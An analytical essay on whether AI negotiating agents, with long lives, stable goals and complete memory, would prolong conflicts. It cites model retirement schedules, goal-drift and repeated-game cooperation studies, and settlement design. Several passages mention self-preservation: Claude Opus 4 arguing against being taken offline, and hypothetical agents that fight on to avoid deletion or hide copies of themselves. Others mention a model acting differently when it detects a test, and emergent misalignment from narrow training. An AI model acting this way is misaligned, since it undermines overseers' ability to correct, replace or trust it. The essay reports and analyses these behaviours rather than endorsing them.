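OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026). It retired the model from ChatGPT on 14 October, according to the company's release notes as collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The model was available in ChatGPT for less than the 186 days that Peter III reigned.

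Software developers, who use models through a programming interface (API), could keep using GPT-5.5, and they usually have longer to adjust. OpenAI's *Deprecations* commits the company to giving them at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. *Model deprecations*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a minimum of 60 days. Both companies put a date in a model's technical name, so readers can estimate how long developers can use each one.

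| Model | Date in its name | Actual or scheduled end of API access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

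The median ruler in the data of Goemans and colleagues lasted about 24 months, longer than four of these six models.

AI companies retire models to save money and computing capacity, and can reverse the decision. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. It has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this and Anthropic's other first steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

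Some AI models have stayed available or come back after being retired. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*), but paying users could still talk to it afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o around the release of GPT-5, then brought it back because some subscribers wanted more time. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT again the following month. The Roman emperor Maximian was older when he returned from retirement, but a company can restore a model with exactly the weights it had before.

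A government that relied on a particular agent could probably pay to keep it running. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and anyone who holds a model's weights can run it for as long as suitable computers exist. Short lifetimes are therefore a better guide to what a government should expect if it rents a model on ordinary commercial terms than to what is technically possible.

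### Whether present agents keep their goals

An agent's goals come partly from training, which shapes its general behavior, and partly from the instructions its user gives for a particular task. Either can stop guiding what the agent does.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure towards competing ones. The best performer, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book. But every model they tested drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with a tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text, which grew as the text got longer. Newer models may do better, but a settlement between states may have to last through decades of correspondence, which could be much longer than the text in these tests.

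Training can change a model's aims far more than the trainers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The study shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but not that ordinary updates do, since the experimenters deliberately chose bad training data. Even so, a rival would have reason to worry whenever the other side retrained its negotiating agent.

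Companies also change their models' behaviour on purpose. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, twice between August and October 2026. The October revision reorganised the guidance around five values and changed some of the default behaviour, according to the notes on Releasebot. A model can also change while keeping its name. In May 2026 OpenAI adjusted the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, and in October it made the version of GPT-6 that free users get more concise and less flattering. These changes are small, but the company could make larger ones in the same way without changing the name that users see.

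Some models have behaved as if they were protecting their aims from such changes. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where the company was about to take it offline. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it sometimes turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". An agent with this tendency might try to keep its goals stable, but it might not succeed. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would retire Opus 4, and did so in June.

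### What agents can remember

A stored record can affect an agent's decision only if the model reads it when making that decision. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Suppose two states use AI agents to manage a border settlement, and the messages and inspection reports come to 20,000 tokens each working day. These records would fill an agent's context window in under eleven weeks. After thirty years, at 250 working days a year, the archive would hold 150 million tokens, and an agent could read less than 1% of it at a time.

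One solution is compaction, which replaces older text with summaries. OpenAI's Agents API, released in September 2026, includes it, along with sessions that let an agent resume earlier work. Summaries save space by leaving out details, and the losses accumulate. If each new summary replaces the last, and a given detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty rounds. A summary can also distort what it keeps. A promise that both sides will "try to avoid" patrols near a bridge might become a ban on patrols, and the agent would then treat an ordinary patrol as a breach.

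Another solution is retrieval, in which the system keeps the full archive and searches it for passages that seem relevant. This avoids repeated summarising, but the agent can use only the passages the search finds. A search for "patrols near the bridge" may miss a report that refers to the same soldiers as "the northern detachment".

A model can also miss a passage that is already in its context window. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, tests this with questions that share few words with the fact that answers them. For example, a text might mention that a character lives beside the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. Later models have much larger windows and may use them better, but the size of a window doesn't show how reliably the model will use a particular line in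 it.

Stored memories also have to be accurate, and someone has to decide what counts as accurate. Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT shows users which stored information shaped an answer and lets them correct or remove anything wrong or out of date. This is useful in a personal assistant, but a government that could edit its negotiating agent's memory this way could delete the evidence of its own breaches. The agent would then treat the other side's retaliation as unprovoked, like the later generations in *Cycles of Conflict* who see an attack but not the mistake behind it.

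These limits may not be permanent. A system could keep every original document, link each summary to its sources and check those sources before an important decision. Such an agent would come much closer to complete memory than any foreign ministry, whose officials can't read thirty years of files before each meeting.

### What would count as an AI party's death

A rival wants to know whether an agent's past conduct still predicts what it will do next. Several events could make past conduct a less reliable guide, each by changing something different.

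| Event | What can stay the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| The company retires the model | The owner, the instructions and the files | Which model makes the decisions |
| The company retrains the model | The name, the owner and the files | Aims and judgement |
| Somebody wipes the agent's memory | Aims and judgement | Knowledge of past promises and injuries |
| The agent gets a new owner | The model and the files | The instructions, and who benefits from the settlement |

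Retiring an AI agent may be less disruptive than retraining it, even though retirement looks most like a leader's death. If the new model reaches the same decisions as the old one, the rival loses little, whereas a retrained agent can have different aims under the same name. Wiping an agent's memory erases its record of both grudges and promises, although the other side still has its own record. A change of owner is closest to a change in a leader's supporting coalition, because the agent works as before but for people who may want something else.

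Most of these changes can be reversed, unlike a human succession. The company can reload the old weights, and the owner can restore the memory from a backup. That could help if an update went wrong, but a rival who welcomed a more conciliatory version of an agent could not be sure that the old version was gone for good.

Many people have already had a new model take over an old one's work. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ordinary chats and from custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files), according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

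Suppose a farming company had been using a custom GPT to manage an agreement with its neighbour over a shared well. After GPT-5.1 was replaced, the agent would have the same name, instructions and files, and could list every promise the two sides had made, but a different model would interpret them. If the agreement let the neighbour take "reasonable" extra water in a drought, GPT-5.1 might have accepted an extra 10%, while its successor might treat that as a breach.

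If the company lets the model decide such questions, replacing it with a new model is a change of leader, though a mild one. The new model has the same owner and instructions, somewhat as Stalin's lieutenants inherited his files and his party. If the company's manager reviews every decision, the model is closer to an adviser, and replacing it is not a change of leader.

Before the switch, the two sides could put the same hundred imaginary disputes to the old and new models and compare the answers, which would tell the neighbour more than it could learn about a human heir. The change would probably matter little if 99 answers matched, but if only 60 did, the neighbour would be dealing with a new party, even if the new model had all the old one's files. The test would cover only disputes that somebody thought to include, and a model that detected the test might answer differently from how it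 would act.

Such a test also requires notice that the model has changed. On OpenAI's forum, the user ShaggyBeats complained in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?* that a ChatGPT setting had switched to a newer model without warning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 when it came out, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. Two people with the same agent before the change could therefore have had different ones afterwards, depending on a menu choice that the people they dealt with couldn't see.

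### The firm or state behind the agent

In the example of the well, the neighbour might not care much which model the farming company used, because the agreement is with the company, which can't normally escape its obligations by changing its software. A firm or state could remain party to a settlement even if it replaced its agents dozens of times, just as the two offices that share the lordship of Andorra outlast their holders. The short lives of present models would then matter much less.

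But firms and states have turnover of their own. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that it matters who controls the people who control AI, as well as whether people can control it at all. Suppose Elizabeth of Russia had used an agent with a complete record of the war with Prussia and perfectly stable goals, the main one being to obey the reigning monarch. It would have worked to keep East Prussia until she died and then helped Peter III give it back, reversing its policy as completely as Russia did without any change in its goals.

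An agent with fixed instructions to hold East Prussia would have behaved differently. Peter would have had to retrain it, replace it or do without it, and if he could have done any of these easily, his accession would have ended the war anyway. The agent would have remained a party to the war after Elizabeth's death only if she had put it beyond Peter's control and given it enough power to keep fighting against his wishes.

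## What language-model agents do with a longer record of past dealings

Researchers have used repeated games to test how much weight language models give to past wrongs. In these experiments, an agent's memory is text in its prompt listing each player's moves in earlier rounds.

### How models respond to a defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once in a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again. But when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models, but it does show that the same record can lead to a permanent grudge or to forgiveness, depending on how the prompt explains it.

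A partner who makes amends may also get a better response than one who merely stops defecting. In a market game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents earn the most combined if each chooses 3.75, but either can earn more for itself by choosing a higher number. In round 6 the experimenters made one agent's partner choose 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5. In round 7 they made the partner choose only 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75. This was a single demonstration, and the conciliatory move was generous.

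Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and measured how often each cooperated immediately after its partner had cooperated or defected. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
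| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and puts Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 in a more forgiving group, although GPT-4.1 cooperated after a defection less often than Gemini 3 Pro did. These figures can't show whether a model holds a grudge, because that depends on what it does once its partner starts cooperating again. A player using tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a defection, but it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. Some of the opponents also defected in every round, and refusing to cooperate with them was sensible.

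### A hostile act in round 10

A hypothetical run shows why a longer memory can either prolong a quarrel or prevent one. Two agents, A and B, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 200 points if they cooperate and 100 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 300 and the other gets nothing. They cooperate for nine rounds, then B defects in round 10 and cooperates from then on, whatever A does.

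Suppose A refuses to cooperate as long as it can see a defection by B, and B defects in round 10. If A sees only the last two rounds, it defects in rounds 11 and 12, and B loses 400 points. Cooperation resumes in round 13, when A can no longer see B's defection. If A sees every round, it never cooperates again, which is how GPT-4 behaved.

Now suppose A tolerates defections in up to a fifth of the rounds it can see. If A can see the whole record in round 11, it finds one defection in ten rounds and keeps cooperating. If it can see only the last two rounds, it finds a defection in one of them and retaliates, which starts a quarrel that the full record would have prevented.

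B may retaliate in turn. If both agents see only the last two rounds and refuse to cooperate while a defection is visible, B responds to A's retaliation by defecting in round 12. From then on, each agent always sees a recent defection, so both keep defecting even though B's original defection is no longer visible by round 13.

If B had cooperated in round 10 and A had misread the move, A would behave the same way, but B's record would show an unprovoked attack by A.

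### Five hundred rounds with a longer record

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested on a much larger scale how the length of the record affects cooperation. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds and told them after each round that there was a 99% chance of another. The agents could see what everyone had done in the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers tested seven models in four games, with three runs for each combination.

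The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above. In the public goods game, three players each have one point to keep or contribute, and the contributions grow by half before all three share them equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2, so each has a reason to claim less than the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they both defect, but one of them can get 20 by defecting alone.

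Most models defected most of the time when they had no history. Seeing a round or two of history usually made them much more cooperative, but a longer record often reduced cooperation. The table gives the cooperation rates with two rounds visible and with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
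| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

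Liu and colleagues find a "memory curse" in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, though some of these cases are weak. Mistral-7B hardly changed in the trust game, and seems to count mainly because it never cooperated much. Results also varied a good deal between runs. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round when it could see ten rounds. When it could see 40, it cooperated only 34% of the time, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three runs.

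In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed high as the record grew, although it dipped to about 90% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game. Most of these combinations are poor tests of forgiveness, because two copies of a model that cooperate from the start have nothing to forgive, however long the record. Games in which a player defected provide better evidence. In the public goods game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B contributed even after another player had kept its point, reasoning that contributing could signal that cooperation was possible.

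No model was consistently forgiving or unforgiving. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see any history, but it almost stopped cooperating in the trust game when the record was long.

### Why cooperation fell

Liu and colleagues counted words in more than 378,000 samples of the models' written reasoning. Defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with long records as with short ones, but words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Where cooperation held, the reasoning contained more talk of the future. The researchers conclude that the models became less able to recognize the benefits of cooperating, rather than more suspicious.

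These counts fit that explanation but can't establish it, because agents that are already fighting have less cooperation to write about. The list of backward-looking words also includes "consistently", which an agent might use about a partner that always cooperates.

The experiment with false histories is more informative. In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 7% to 97% and Gemma-3-12B's from 10% to 84%. The increases were smaller for GPT-OSS-20B, from 3% to 36%, and Mistral-7B, from 35% to 45%. The prompt was as long as before, so the content of the record must have caused the change.

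All five models in this test also cooperated more than they had with only two rounds of real history, when Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated about 51% of the time. A long record of peace therefore led to more cooperation than a short memory did. A long record harmed cooperation when it was full of defections, many of which the agents had committed in response to each other.

Giving agents a made-up record of peaceful dealings would be a dangerous remedy between real rivals, because an agent that believed the record would trust a partner that had cheated it dozens of times.

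The other remedy was to retrain Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the retrained model cooperated at least 96% of the time in all four games, including the three it had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues filtered the examples for forward-looking reasoning, regardless of the action that followed, but 98% of those that passed ended in cooperation, so Mistral-7B may simply have learned to cooperate. Cooperating this often worked well against copies of itself, but would earn low payoffs against a partner that kept defecting.

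Asking the models to act without writing out any reasoning had mixed effects. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate in the trust game rose from 7% to 100% when it did not reason first. Gemma-3-12B's rate in the public goods game fell from 53% to zero.

In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) found that even one round of memory could reduce cooperation. They put 100 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, in a simulated space where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. The agents cooperated 90% of the time with no memory of earlier rounds, 26% with one round and 8% with three. Unlike the agents in *The Memory Curse*, those without memory could still see what their neighbours were currently doing, which may be why they cooperated so much. The researchers had also given each agent a personality, including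 a neuroticism score. When they left the personalities out, cooperation broadly persisted with longer memory.

### A grudge and a rational use of the record

Gemma-3-12B's reasoning in the trust game shows how these models differ from a rational agent with complete memory. With two past rounds visible, the model chose to cooperate in round 3 to break a run of defections. With 80 visible, it was still defecting in round 256, and its reasoning was that its partner always defected and there was no reason to change.

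The agent would have lost at most 4 points by cooperating once against a defector. A return to mutual cooperation would have gained it 6 extra points a round, and with a 99% chance of each further round, it could expect about 100 more rounds. The attempt was therefore worth making even with a 1% chance of success. A rational agent would also check the record for earlier failed attempts, and might give up if there were many.

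Agents in *The Memory Curse* saw at most 80 of the 500 rounds, so the paper did not test complete memory either. Every player also saw the same accurate record, so it did not test the misreadings that start spirals in *Cycles of Conflict*. The first defections came from the models' own choices, which vary somewhat at random.

The agents had no lasting stakes, since a model told to maximise its points loses nothing when its score is low, and a defeat in one round doesn't leave it weaker in the next. Small changes in the set-up can also greatly affect the results. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models defected much more when the payoffs were very small, and they often reversed their behaviour when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. The experiments are good evidence that a longer record can make some models less cooperative, but they don't show how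 often this would happen between agents managing a real settlement.

### When one agent takes over from another

Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested what happens when a new agent inherits an old one's work, using 56 small simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played a world eight times and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain of eight did about as well as the single agent had after four attempts.

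When each new agent received the complete record instead of a note, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did not itself reduce performance. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was greatest.

These agents had no rival, but in a settlement, a note recording only B's defection in round 10 would leave out the nine peaceful rounds before it.

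Advice from earlier agents can make later ones more cooperative or less. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave each agent 10 units of a resource and let it donate some to another agent, which received twice the amount given. After each generation, the best-scoring half stayed, and newcomers wrote strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Over ten generations, donations rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase, according to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tended to shift in a particular direction whenever they wrote new strategies, regardless of which agents had survived.

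Affonso's results show that changing an agent's model can greatly change its behaviour. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Every model had the full history of its game, so a missing record does not explain these differences.

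## What rivals that never die or forget would lose, and what could replace it

Companies now replace their AI models every year or two, and the replacements can behave very differently. If agents lasted indefinitely instead, there would be an argument for expecting their conflicts to be worse than human ones:

1. When human rulers die or leave office, or people forget an injury, some conflicts end and rivals revise some bad settlements.
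2. AI agents with long lives, stable goals and complete memory would have no such release.
3. Nothing else would do the same work.
4. So their conflicts would be harder to end and their settlements harder to revise.

The evidence only partly supports step 1. Leaders who inherit a war are more likely than those who started it to end it without winning, but most keep fighting. Some memories fade within a generation or two, but hatred of Jews in German towns lasted for centuries. A change of leader can also break a peace, as it did in Silesia in 1740.

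Even if every step were right, the agents would not necessarily spend more time at war. Suppose that with human rulers a peace has a 4% chance of breaking down each year and a war has a 30% chance of ending, and that both chances halve without turnover. The average war then lasts almost seven years instead of just over three, but the average peace lasts 50 years instead of 25. Rivals spend about 12% of their time at war in both cases. Losing turnover would increase that share only if turnover raises the chance of a war ending by a larger proportion than it raises the chance of a peace breaking down. Studies of turnover usually measure one effect or the other, in different samples, so they can't show which is larger.

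Step 2 describes agents that don't exist yet, and it leaves out the possibility that a party can change its policy without changing its aims. An agent that wants income from a province should stop fighting for it once the war costs more than the province is worth, even if no successor takes over. The lack of turnover matters most when the aim itself is hostile.

Step 3 is the weakest, because people could design agreements and agents to do some of what death and forgetting do now.

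### How each mechanism would carry over

A human leader who began a war may fight on because he would lose office if he accepted a poor settlement. An agent has no office to lose, but its owners could create the same incentive by punishing failure. Suppose they delete half of the agents that settle without winning, and another year of war brings a 10% chance of victory. An agent that wants to continue existing can then cut its risk of deletion from 50% to 45% by fighting for another year. Owners who want an agent to tell them when a war is lost should therefore not make its survival depend on winning. This would not help if the owner is a president who began the war and fears for his own job, because he can order the agent to continue.

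If a rival will never leave, waiting for it to go is pointless, and a state that finds peace burdensome may prefer to attack. But the state could also wait for the rival to change. In the earlier example, the state kept the peace if the rival had at least a 1 in 19 chance of leaving each year. It would also keep the peace if there were the same chance each year that the rival's owners would retrain it to be less threatening.

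Long-lived agents would also avoid some of the dangers of succession. Rivals would have no unknown successors to test, so the turnover trap could arise only once, when the agents first met. That test might be severe, though, because a reputation for toughness is worth more to an agent that will use it for centuries. And no agreement would lose its force because the agent that signed it had gone. That helps if the terms are good, but it also removes a chance to change bad ones.

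Leader-specific punishment might stop working, because an owner could order an agent to cheat, blame the agent if the cheating was discovered, and replace it with another that had the same aims. If other states gave each replacement a clean record, the owner could do this repeatedly.

Complete memory can help or hinder peace. If both sides can see how each act looked to the other, they can identify a misreading and avoid a feud. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that, in their model, leaders who are confident that the other side started a conflict tend to fight, while those who are unsure are peaceful. An accurate record of a deliberate attack removes the doubt that might have led a later generation to try a friendly act.

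A record of wars is also much less useful than a record of why they began. Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti (2013), in *War Signals*, model two groups that trade in peacetime and learn from past wars how far they can trust each other. In their model, an accidental war can destroy trust for good because the groups know that it happened but not why. War also disrupts trade, so the groups have fewer dealings that might correct their mistrust.

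### Two towns and a harbour

An example of two towns that share a harbour indefinitely can help separate the effects of long life, fixed goals and complete memory. Each town earns 2 a year if both keep their agreement and nothing if both break it. If only one breaks it, that town earns 3 and the other loses 1.

First, two ships collide in fog, and the southern town mistakes the accident for an attack. Years later, the northern ruler deliberately seizes a southern fleet. Finally, engineers dig a deep-water berth that only one town can use, and both want it.

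At first, both towns have mortal rulers. Each ruler has a 10% chance of leaving office every year, successors' aims vary, and records are patchy. The table shows what happens if only one of these conditions changes.

| What changes | Collision in fog | Deliberate seizure | Average standoff over the berth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A feud starts, and ends when a later ruler doubts its cause | The south can make peace with the next northern ruler | 7 years |
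| Only long life | A feud starts, and ends when a ruler loses track of its cause | The culprit stays in power, but his aims may change or the south may forget | 22 years |
| Only fixed goals | A feud starts, and ends when a later ruler doubts its cause | Every northern ruler wants what the culprit wanted | 7 years, or 22 if the rulers care about the town's future after they die |
| Only complete memory | No feud, if the towns share their records | Every southern ruler knows about the seizure, but also who ordered it | 7 years |

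The standoffs come from a version of Fearon's bargaining model in which neither side knows how much the other loses from delay. If the berth is worth 1 a year, and a town loses between 1 and 2 for each year without agreement, the average delay is about 1.08/r years, where r is the yearly discount rate. An immortal ruler's rate is 5%, while a mortal ruler who cares only about his own time in office adds his 10% yearly chance of leaving, for a total of 15%. As r approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit. The towns could avoid much of this delay by taking turns or paying for the berth, but Fearon's model doesn't allow such compromises.

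A mortal ruler who wants the town to prosper for ever is therefore as patient as an immortal one, and bargains as hard. Long life also matters less if rulers' aims still shift over time, because the south can wait for the northern ruler to change his mind.

If all three conditions change together, the southern agent remembers the seizure, still faces the agent that carried it out and knows that the northern agent's aims are the same. Its distrust is then reasonable, because the seizure is still good evidence of what the northern agent might do. A human ruler could at least hope that the evidence was out of date after sixty years. Because the northern agent's aims have not changed, decades of good conduct would also remain informative, unless it had behaved well only because it was weak.

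### Agreements that expire

If the towns' agreement expired every five years, they could revise it regularly without waiting for anyone to die. They might also reach agreement sooner. Fearon finds that states bargain for less time when the deal will be short-lived, because they gain less by holding out. With a discount factor of 0.95, the berth is worth 20 to a town that wins it for ever but only about 4.5 to one that wins it for five years. The difference would be smaller if having the berth first made it easier to keep.

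An expiry date can also weaken the agreement. In the last year, a town that cheats has no future cooperation under the agreement to lose. If its partner expects this, the partner may cheat a year earlier, and the same reasoning can lead to cheating in every year before that. Fearon notes that the problem depends on both sides knowing exactly when their dealings will end. Agents that expected to sign another agreement would still have future cooperation to lose.

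Renewal is more dangerous when one side expects to be weaker by then. It may do better to fight now than to accept worse terms later. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, uses a model in which the declining side fights if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning a war now and after the shift in power, and c is what war costs the declining side, as a share of a year's harbour revenue. Suppose c is 0.2 and the rival's chance rises from 30% to 70%. The declining side then fights if its discount factor is above 0.5. At 0.95, a rise from 30% to 32% is enough. This is partly because the model assumes that the winner keeps the whole prize for ever, which few real wars achieve.

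Tingley tested the theory on students who divided a sum of money in pairs, with 36 people in each version of the experiment. After every round, the computer continued the game with a known probability. The student who was about to lose bargaining power could accept an offer, or reject it and pay for a lottery over the whole sum. Once they had some experience, students rejected 63% of first offers when the chance of continuing was 0.7 and 51% when it was 0.3. That difference could be due to chance (p = .08), but it was clearer among offers of at least half the money (61% against 45%). The theory doesn't explain why rejections were so common, since it predicts none when the chance of continuing is 0.3.

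For patient agents, then, a fixed renewal date could bring forward the conflict it was meant to prevent. They might avoid this by agreeing in advance on a formula for the new terms, so that the stronger side couldn't dictate them. They would also have to choose the time between renewals carefully. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that advanced AI could think much faster than people and so speed up wars and shifts of power. If so, far more might change in five years than it does now.

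The same report suggests that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. The towns could apply this by letting their citizens, but not the agents, reopen the harbour agreement.

It also suggests, more speculatively, that rivals could jointly build AI systems to represent all their interests and give them enough military power to enforce a compromise. This would address the commitment problem, because a town that grew stronger could not use its strength to demand more. But an enforcer with no way to change the terms would make a bad settlement almost permanent. The town that expected to grow stronger would also have the least reason to hand over its weapons.

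### Replacing the agent on a schedule

Owners could imitate mortality more directly by replacing their negotiating agents every ten years. Replacement would release the towns from an old quarrel only if the new agents decided differently. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting AI systems to an earlier state so that their aims do not change, so a town could replace its agent with a reset copy every decade and still have the same negotiator. To avoid this, the two towns could jointly test a group of different agents and choose each replacement from it at random, though an owner who wanted the whole harbour would have little reason to agree.

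An agent that cares what happens after its removal also has a reason to act before it is removed. It might seize the berth, sign an agreement that binds its successor or hide a copy of itself. The other town may also strike early if it expects a tougher replacement. Replacing both agents on the same day would reduce the danger if it left the balance of power unchanged. In the formula above, p₁ and p₂ would then be equal, so no shift in power would give either side a reason to fight.

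New agents would bring back some uncertainty about resolve, though the towns could test them before making the switch. The switch might also be reversed, because an owner who disliked the new agent's concessions could reload the old one.

### Limits on old grievances

The towns could keep complete records but agree not to act on offences older than a set age, much as the Athenian amnesty restricted prosecutions without requiring anyone to forget. A town that broke the agreement would lose cooperation for a fixed number of years, then start afresh.

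The limit must be longer for offences that bring larger gains. A town gains 1 from ordinary cheating and loses 2 for each year without cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.95, a one-year limit deters such cheating. If the northern town gains 30 by seizing the fleet, the limit has to be 31 years. If it gains 40, even permanent punishment is too weak. Small offences could therefore lapse quickly without encouraging more of them, but applying the same short limit to every offence would encourage large ones.

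A deadline could also provoke the victim. If the southern town knows it will lose the right to retaliate next year, it may retaliate now, even though it would otherwise have been willing to wait.

Deleting old records would stop an agent from consulting them, but letting a party delete the evidence of its own conduct is risky. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) models a firm that serves a long series of customers, each of whom sees only the reviews still online. An honest firm always supplies good quality and never deletes anything, but an opportunistic firm can supply bad quality and then delete the review, which costs less than supplying good quality.

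Customers in this model can't tell a new firm from an old one that has deleted its past. They expect an old, honest firm to have a long record, so a short record looks suspicious even if every review in it is good. An opportunistic firm still gains from a long enough good record, but building one takes so long that over its life the firm earns little more than it would if nobody trusted it. This happens even when only a small share of firms are opportunistic, if firms last long enough.

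Long life therefore makes the problem worse. If agents usually lasted for centuries, one with only three years of clean records would seem to be hiding something. Pei also considers honest firms that commit to revealing only part of their history. Shortening the visible record helps only if honest firms are common from the start, which suggests that limits on records would work worst between rivals who already distrust each other.

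Pei's customers, however, each deal with the firm only once and rely on the public record. The two towns each keep their own record of what the other did, so neither can erase its offences by deleting its own files. They would have to delete each other's records, or each promise to delete its own list of grievances, and then check that the deletions had happened.

Checking that a file has been deleted is hard because digital files are easy to copy. Suppose inspectors search a random 90% of the places where the southern town could store its file on the seizure. A single hidden copy has a 10% chance of escaping the search. If the town has hidden five copies in different places, the chance that at least one escapes is 41%. *AGI and Lock-in* describes storing copies in many places as a protection against accidents, but this also protects files that an owner has promised to delete. Each town would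 have a reason to hide a copy, since a town that kept its file when the other didn't would know more in every later dispute.

It may be easier to check what an agent can read when it makes a decision. For each dispute, the southern town could start a fresh copy of its agent and give it only the last ten years of files, while northern inspectors watched. Even then, the agent might have learned about the seizure during training, and its owner could read the old files and change its instructions.

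### Punishments that end

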